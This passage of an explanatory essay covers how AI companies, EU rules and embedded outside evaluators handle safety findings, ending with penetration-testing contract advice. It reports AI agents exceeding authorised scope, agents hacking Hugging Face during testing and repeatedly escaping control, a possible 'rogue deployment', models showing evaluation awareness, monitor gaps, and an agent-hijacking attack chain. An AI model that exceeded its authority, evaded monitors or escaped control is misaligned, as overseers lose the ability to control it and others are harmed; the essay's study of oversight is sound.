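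Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause that applied if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took a danger seriously, while a Risk Report in which the company admits high risk and justifies deployment anyway would attract much less attention.

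The new policy makes it easier for managers to accept an evaluator's finding and to proceed once they have. Whether this is an improvement depends on what they would have done under the old policy. If they would have disputed the finding to avoid a pause, the company now at least has a reason to admit the danger. If they would have paused, the evaluator has lost the rule that gave her evidence its effect.

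### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. The Decoder reports that management makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the April 2025 framework lets the board reverse them. The advisory group can therefore escalate a finding, but it can't stop a release itself. Since its members are company leaders, some may also run teams that want the release.

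On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were reaching thresholds that in many cases dated back to 2023. On September 1, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra, and it does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November.

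OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With a safety case, the people who want to proceed bear the burden of proof, which a traditional test report leaves with the evaluator.

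However, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. It does not say which determinations must go to the group or the committee, or whether an evaluator can send one there when her manager disagrees.

It is also unclear who does the evaluating. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Moving evaluators into other teams can put them under managers who are responsible for the risks they test.

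Google DeepMind relies on committees. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, the company set alert thresholds below the capability levels it considered dangerous. When a model reached one, a response plan went to governance bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council for approval. A model that had reached a dangerous level could become generally available only after the appropriate body judged its safety case adequate. This gave a committee the kind of authority over releases that a security architect might hold. The framework gave examples of committees but didn't assign each decision to one, so a prospective evaluator would have to ask which committee decides and who sits on it.

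### The European rules on responsibility

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have largely chosen these arrangements for themselves. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail on how a company should divide the work. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and Freund note that the code's Safety and Security chapter makes the Act's relevant provisions more concrete.

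The chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks. A board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages them. Executives such as the head of research or product are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Internal auditors or outside assessors tell the board whether the process is adequate. The company must give all these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

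This is close to the three lines model. The code requires that the executive who monitors the risk owners not also be responsible for the research or product development that creates the risk. An evaluator who reports to this executive therefore has at least one senior manager who isn't in charge of the launch. But the code doesn't require the company to let that executive block a release, so the finding may still end up with someone who is in charge of the launch.

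Anthropic keeps its legal compliance in separate documents, so the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't show whom it has chosen for each responsibility.

### A release that internal tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release after finding in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent with this fault, asked to repair one program, might also change another that nobody mentioned. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

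The company's own tests revealed a problem before release, and its leaders gave up a launch date because of it, which is the outcome an internal evaluator hopes for.

Circumstances made it unusually easy for OpenAI to act on the finding, however. After the Hugging Face attack, nobody at the company could dismiss an agent that exceeds its authority as a theoretical concern, and regulators were watching. OpenAI also still had a new product to sell, because it had begun rolling out the earlier GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported. The same finding might not have stopped a flagship release in June.

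OpenAI had already accepted expensive delays over the summer, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold, along with much of its work on Astra and cybersecurity. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay halted until the training runs met the new requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Before July, a safety team asking for such delays and spending would have had to justify them without a real attack as evidence.

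### Claims that findings lose to schedules

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused the company of going ahead without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability.

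Both sides in this dispute accepted that the model had reached High, but they disagreed about what the rule required. When a threshold is open to interpretation, whoever interprets it can decide whether a finding has consequences. The models in the July attack reportedly worked independently for days, which, according to Fortune, would seem to meet OpenAI's own test for long-range autonomy.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a broader accusation on November 16, 2026, when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. He blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring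 safe testing and development.

Bonta's office claims that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If both claims are true, the company had warnings, and either someone received them and decided to continue, or they never reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests.

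No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that he said every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations evaluate its systems from inside the company.

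The number of incidents alone can't show that schedules took priority over evaluators' findings. A company that looks hard for escapes will record more of them than one that doesn't, and some of the incidents may have been minor or led to immediate repairs. Better evidence would be dated reports from OpenAI's evaluators, the replies they received, and the names of the people who allowed testing to continue. California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it will keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

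## What can outside evaluators see, publish and escalate inside AI companies?

Nobody can tell how well OpenAI's safeguards work from California's accusations and the company's replies alone. An outside evaluator might be able to find out and tell the public, if OpenAI shows her enough and lets her publish the result.

### From a remote connection to a desk in the building

Most outside evaluators have worked through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model and receive answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about what the company's models can do and how well its safeguards work.

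Outside evaluators can often learn what a model can do through an API alone. They could also count how often an agent escapes from their own sandbox. But they would not learn whether the developer's sandbox holds, whether the developer's monitoring software would detect an escape, or whether anyone reads the alerts at night.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that answering such questions requires an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work with the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. Evaluators can then use each source to help check the others. For example, they might read in a written procedure that monitoring covers every agent, then hear from an engineer over lunch that one team's agents aren't monitored. They could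 check the logs to see whether she is right.

Embedded evaluators can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Checkpoints can show warning signs that disappear before release. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, which found that the rate at which the model expressed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model might later learn to stop expressing this awareness, and a tester who saw only the finished version would then miss it.

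Developers worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Working on site partly addresses this worry, because evaluators can use company laptops and leave all the data in the building. A developer may be willing to show supervised evaluators files on site that it would never send them.

### The first engagements of 2026

In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment was a one-off, and a company that decides when to invite an evaluator can choose a time when it expects a good result.

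METR examined more companies, in less depth, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four companies, which did not need their approval.

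The report concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such a deployment highly robust against security measures.

Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Such withdrawals could distort the evidence. If twelve companies took part, four received a serious finding and two of those four withdrew, the public would see serious findings in two of ten assessments, or 20%, when the true share was a third.

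METR also acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a lack of criticism of a particular company does not imply praise.

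In the next engagement, after the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so the investigators could clarify questions and address gaps in earlier drafts.

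The three researchers could not query the model involved or look at the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had far more material than they could read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Because the three had only six days, their inquiry could explain parts of the incident but could not certify that OpenAI had found everything.

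METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. On site, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The company said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

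### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in the autumn

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

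At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception in models late in training, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

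| | Anthropic: September pledge and October agreement with METR | OpenAI: November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| People and duration | Six people, with three tiers of evaluator; ongoing access pledged | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Tools and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Apollo: selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. METR: samples from one training run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected internal tests. Goodfire: internal models and systems |
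| Staff contact | Broadly the employees whom internal risk assessors can reach | Apollo and Transluce: employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Findings, including unfavourable ones | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one report, with no results on internal-only models. Goodfire: lessons as the work proceeds |
| Redaction | Security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third parties' confidential information | Apollo: confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
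| Disputes and escalation | METR's report on the March pilot describes no formal procedure | Transluce: first an OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which evaluators can also approach directly |

The Anthropic column lists broader access, but much of it depends on Amodei's pledge. A fair comparison will need evidence of how often each company refuses requests. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to provide some of this evidence by publishing what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

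Goodfire differs from the others because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for the company. Such work could make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI has held back from release, the board's committee would read about it, but Transluce couldn't publish the finding.

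### What a redaction can remove

A redaction right lets the developer remove specified information from a report before publication. Suppose an evaluator writes, "The monitor missed all messages from the coding agents on 12 of 40 days because an update had disconnected it." The developer might remove the numbers, the name of the system and the cause as confidential. The published sentence would then read, "The monitor missed some messages", which is true, but a reader couldn't tell whether the monitor failed for an hour or for almost a third of the period.

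The damage from a redaction depends partly on whether the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. In the July and August test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. The November agreements are a clear improvement because both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how restrictions affected their conclusions.

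OpenAI has also agreed not to redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. This may be hard to enforce, because nearly every unfavourable finding about a company's internal systems contains something confidential. OpenAI could therefore cite confidentiality, legitimately, to remove a passage that also embarrasses it. Apollo can then publish its conclusion but not the evidence, and readers have to decide whether to trust the conclusion.

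Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control over them. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether the redactions were material. Developers would also publish which recommendations they intend to adopt, with a timetable, and explain any they reject. This would help readers distinguish findings the company disputes from those it accepts but hasn't acted on.

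### What an evaluator can do with an employee's word

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest people to authorise, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo can't publish information from these conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

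An OpenAI engineer might tell an Apollo evaluator that his team switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power. The evaluator can search the monitor's logs for a gap, and if she finds one, she no longer has to rely on the engineer's word. If the logs are outside her agreed access, she has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, she can report the refusal but not what the engineer told her.

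A rule like this is reasonable because employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and a company shouldn't have to see an offhand remark presented in a public report as an official admission. But a request for attestation also reveals to the company what somebody has said. If only four people on the approved list knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably work out who talked, which does little to reassure employees who already fear retaliation.

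The rule also works best for facts that leave a record. An engineer's judgement that her team would never delay a launch over a safety test may be the most useful thing an evaluator hears, but evaluators can't confirm it from logs, and the company is unlikely to attest to it.

### Is this employee-like access?

Several critics think OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she says, and evaluators could learn from Slack what the approved employees hadn't thought to mention.

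Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. METR wrote then that evaluators would ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including to code and infrastructure.

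Transluce agrees with the critics on the central point, saying that its access is more than outside evaluators have generally had but "not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that the agreements exist at all and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He suspects that the company is retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

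OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the evaluators are getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. This may well be true, but Altman promised access like an employee's, and an employee can message a colleague without the company's approval.

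The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while negotiations were still under way.

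Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. The dispute matters because one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to assess is that training did not encourage models to subvert human control. Evidence from one part of training could disprove this claim but not prove it, because another part might have encouraged subversion. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

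In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, an evaluator might have had to publish an inconclusive report without explaining why, leaving readers to assume that the science was difficult. Evaluators who complain publicly may still lose future access.

### Can six people cover a whole developer?

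Even with full access, a small team can examine only a fraction of what a large company does. Apollo's six people will provide about two person-years of work over four months. They have to cover training, testing and internal use at a company whose systems change every week.

A calculation shows what a team of this size can do. The numbers are invented. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and 20 of them accidentally reward deception. If the evaluators read 200 environments at random, each flawed one has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that they find at least one is:

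1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

If they read 1,000, it rises to 1 − 0.90^20, or about 88%. At an hour per environment, reading them would take six people just over four weeks. So the team could answer one well-defined question fairly well, but would have about three months left for everything else.

The result depends on the evaluators choosing the sample. If the company selects the 1,000 environments, it may unintentionally leave out the flawed ones, for instance by offering only those with tidy documentation. Six people who can look anywhere may learn more than sixty who see only what the company selects. The evaluators could cover more with AI agents, but Greenblatt's experience at OpenAI suggests they would have to spend some of the time saved checking the agents' work.

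Charnock and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Because they stay, the inspectors learn how the plant normally runs and notice when something changes. For the same reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of AI developers, with visits of flexible length as a stopgap. But evaluators who stay a long time can become too friendly with the staff, which is one argument for rotating them.

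### When the developer declines to fix it

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a company's monitor doesn't detect a whole class of its agents' actions. Fixing the gap would idle the agents for two weeks. The head of research agrees that the gap exists but thinks an accident is unlikely and declines to stop work. Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to arrange what happens next.

Without a formal procedure, the evaluator has nobody else to take her report to once she has handed it over. The company may still fix the problem. Anthropic repaired one of the weaknesses that METR found in March less than 24 hours after hearing of it. But managers don't need much persuading when a repair is quick, and METR's public report describes no process for cases where Anthropic refuses to make one. In the invented case, the evaluator can only put more pressure on the company by publishing, and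 the contract may let the company delay or restrict that.

The second option is to send findings to a designated senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for the company's response. The head of research can then no longer suppress the report, because the officer must review it too. If she can order the two-week stop, the procedure may settle the matter. But she works for the same company and may want to play down an awkward finding. She may also lack the authority to impose an expensive repair, and might then sign a risk acceptance instead.

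Under the third option, an unresolved concern goes to an oversight body such as the board, whose members can overrule both the head of research and the safety officer. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to this, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. However, the escalation route Transluce describes is for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions of its work. Transluce doesn't mention cases where OpenAI accepts a finding but declines to act on it, though the committee could presumably take up the matter after reading the report.

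A board also needs to learn when a repair was never made, but an evaluator who leaves after six weeks may not find out until her next visit, if there is one. Somebody must decide which findings are serious enough to go to the board, and Charnock and colleagues leave those criteria open. If the threshold is vague, the evaluator and the company will argue about whether she may escalate a finding.

The fourth option, a largely unredacted report to a government body, is the only one that takes the decision away from people who answer for the company's success. The contract could reserve such reports for extreme cases, such as a likely violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety, and name the agency in advance. In the invented case, the head of research would have to consider that an official might order the repair. But a company that takes part voluntarily could refuse to sign such a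 contract or stop inviting evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators escalate first to the senior employee and the board, and would add escalation to government as assessments mature. This order is sensible if the alternative is no assessment, but it means that a board determined to proceed can do so for now. The researchers favour embedded assessment, and they thank Meinke and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, among others, for comments. They nevertheless say that an evaluator should be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation if the agreed route fails.

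### What government evaluators can do

Escalating to a government helps only if the body that receives the report can act on it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. They bring technical skill and knowledge of national security, but these agreements don't give them the power to block a release.

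Outside evaluators can change what a company does. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined the weaknesses with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

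Early access helped CAISI understand how the product's parts fitted together. The case also shows why an evaluator should have time to return to a finding that looks harmless. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have rated the two weaknesses as low severity, and OpenAI might have delayed fixing them.

The European Commission has legal powers that neither institute gets from a voluntary agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk on a large scale, it can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market or have the developer withdraw or recall it, and it can fine developers that don't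 comply.

An evaluator who finds a problem that a company refuses to fix would therefore have more to gain from reporting it to the Commission than to CAISI, if her contract or whistleblower law allowed it. But the power to keep a model off the market has less effect on models that a developer uses only internally. Blocking sales in Europe would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing.

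## What should a contract to find failures specify?

An outside consultant's right to examine a system, interrupt a busy manager or go over his head comes from her contract. No law gives her powers like those the European Commission has over AI developers, and she has no rank in the client's organisation, so an engineer can ignore her emails without risking a poor performance review. If the contract omits something she needs, she has to ask for it as a favour.

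Two public guides cover much of what the contract should contain. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), also known as NIST Special Publication 800-115, gives NIST's advice to US federal agencies. Experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find weaknesses, wrote *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES). Both guides deal mainly with computer networks, but most of their advice also suits AI products.

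### The question and the systems

The contract should begin with the question the client wants answered, such as "Can one customer make our support agent reveal another customer's records?" The consultant then knows where to start and what would count as an answer. If the assignment is only to "review the security of our support agent," it has no natural end, and the two sides could argue for months about whether she has done it.

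The contract should then specify the scope, meaning the systems she will test. For an AI product, this should include the model's version, its instructions and the tools it can use, because a change to any of these could make her results out of date. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend listing the systems she must not touch, such as a payroll database that the client can't risk disrupting.

The price should depend on the work involved, not just the number of systems. PTES gives the example of a client that pays $100,000 to test 100 network addresses, or $1,000 each. If the client later wants one complicated application tested, $1,000 would pay for only a fraction of the work, and an underpaid tester has a reason to be less thorough.

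### Permission from someone entitled to give it

Much of what a penetration tester does would be a crime without permission, and a client can't give permission for systems that belong to someone else. If another company hosts some of the client's systems, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The maker of an AI product can therefore let a consultant attack its own software, but not the model supplier's servers.

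In 2019, two testers went to jail after a misunderstanding about who could authorize their work. Iowa's court administration had hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. The Associated Press (2019) reported in September that the $75,000 contract named the Dallas County Courthouse as a target. The court administration's head of information technology had signed it.

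Just after midnight on September 11, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of Coalfire found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it, opened the latch with a plastic cutting board and set off an alarm. Then they waited for the police, as their procedure required, and showed the deputies a letter listing state employees who could vouch for them.

The deputies called some of the people on the list and seemed satisfied, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. One contact hadn't answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The contract let the testers impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not force doors open or tamper with alarms. Leonard thought they had done both, although Coalfire denied that they had tried to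 turn off the alarm. He arrested the testers, who spent nearly 24 hours in custody.

Coalfire had used a similar letter for an earlier test in 2015. People sometimes call it a "get out of jail free" letter, according to *Statement of Facts* (2026), which gives the testers' side of a later lawsuit. In 2019 the letter failed because nobody responsible for the building had agreed to the test. The sheriff's office provided security for the courthouse, and several county offices unconnected with the courts used the building. Nobody had told the county about the test, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a summary of a hearing three weeks after the arrests.

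Court officials told the senators that they didn't control the courthouses and had told Coalfire so in 2015, but might not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire had drafted the new contract from the old documents, and the court's lawyers hadn't reviewed it. The contract required approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officials knew of no request for approval. DeMercurio and Wynn say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the client had specifically asked them to test after-hours entry.

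In October, the Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm the courts hired to investigate had found the contract ambiguous and the supervision poor. The firm thought the greatest problem was the failure to consider the effect on the counties. The state courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

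Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the client hadn't wanted the company to warn local police, and that state officials hadn't warned the police either. Secrecy makes a test more realistic, but the sheriff could have known about it without telling the deputies on patrol. Few clients commission break-in tests often enough to think of checking who needs to agree. The security consultant Chris Nickerson put much of the responsibility on testing companies, which should know to ask whether the state, the city and the building's owner have all agreed.

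Prosecutors reduced the felony burglary charges to misdemeanour trespass, then dropped them on January 30, 2020. The two men sued the county and Leonard. On January 21, 2026, they agreed to settle for $600,000, according to their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. He says that state law made their client, the court administration, immune.

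DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that the county courthouse test was authorised. But a settlement isn't a court ruling, and Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that after prosecutors dropped the charges, Leonard still insisted the testers had acted illegally.

In October 2019, the Iowa Supreme Court ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that the court administrator personally approve each one, with input from sheriffs and others. These rules might well have prevented the arrests. The court also banned physical break-ins and entry outside business hours, so testers can no longer check what a burglar could do at night.

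To protect the consultant, the contract should have a signature line for everyone who controls a system or building in the test. She should also call each emergency contact beforehand to check that they will answer and that they know what she has permission to do.

### Rules of engagement and access dates

The rules of engagement set out how and when the consultant may test, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Scarfone and colleagues want the rules to specify when testers must stop and how they may resume. A consultant who finds signs of a real intruder, for example, should usually stop testing the affected systems so that the client's staff don't confuse her actions with the intruder's. She should also log every command, because people may blame her for any failure that happens while she is testing.

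The contract should say when the tester gets access as well as when she must finish. If the client takes a week to create her accounts and the end date stays the same, a three-week test becomes a two-week test. The contract can extend the end date by the length of the delay, or let her state in the report which tests she had to drop. PTES advises testers to add 20% to their time estimates for interruptions, so a 15-day estimate becomes 18 days.

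### Deliverables, severity and the retest

The contract should require a report that gives the evidence for each finding, its severity and the test conditions. A one-page summary for the board can help, since few directors will read long logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings about AI systems should also state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A model can change within a month, so an old report may mislead people about the current version.

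Both sides should agree on the definition of each severity level before anyone knows the results. "Critical" might mean that an outsider can read other people's private records. The consultant should assign the rating, and the client can add a written objection. If the client could change the rating, a manager might downgrade a critical finding to moderate to avoid the deadline that comes with a critical rating.

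The contract should set, for each severity level, a deadline for the client to acknowledge a finding. To acknowledge it, the client only has to say who is responsible for the finding and what that person intends to do.

The contract should also include a paid retest after the repairs, because "fixed" in the client's records may mean only that someone closed the ticket. Scarfone and colleagues say testers can verify a repair only by repeating the original test. With an AI product, the consultant should also try variations, because engineers can block the exact message she used and an attacker might still succeed by rephrasing it.

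She also has to repeat the attack enough times to tell whether the repair worked, just as an evaluator needs many clean trials before calling escapes rare. If the attack originally worked in 10% of attempts and the repair did nothing, 20 independent attempts would all fail about 12% of the time. It takes 29 attempts to bring this chance below 5%.

PTES recommends doing the retest within a fixed period after the final report. If the client wants more time, it should still pay on the original date. Otherwise a client that never repairs anything could put off paying.

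### Getting past the sponsor

A consultant needs a clause that lets her write to a named person above the sponsor, the manager who commissions the review, if he does nothing about a finding. The sponsor is often also the risk owner. PTES recommends that the emergency contact list include someone in the client's upper management, but that contact is for urgent problems, such as a crashed server, so the consultant needs a separate clause for neglected findings.

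The confidentiality clause must allow escalation. The client has good reason to want secrecy, since the report would help an attacker. But forbidding her to discuss findings with anyone except the sponsor would cancel the escalation clause. The confidentiality clause should list everyone who may receive the findings and allow any report that the law requires. If she will publish anything, the contract also needs publication terms, as the embedded assessments at OpenAI do.

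A client that can end the contract at any time without paying could do so on the day the consultant reports a critical finding. The termination clause should require the client to pay her for the days she has worked, and require her to hand over everything she has found. It should also let her escalate those findings after the contract ends.

### A sample statement of work

A statement of work is the part of a contract that describes a particular job. In the invented example below, the online shop with two million customers hires a consultant to try to break into its new support agent, as the shop's security architect required. The shop plans to launch the agent on April 26, 2027. The consultant will work for 20 days at $1,500 a day.

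| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Can anyone make the agent reveal another customer's records, or issue a refund that no employee has confirmed? |
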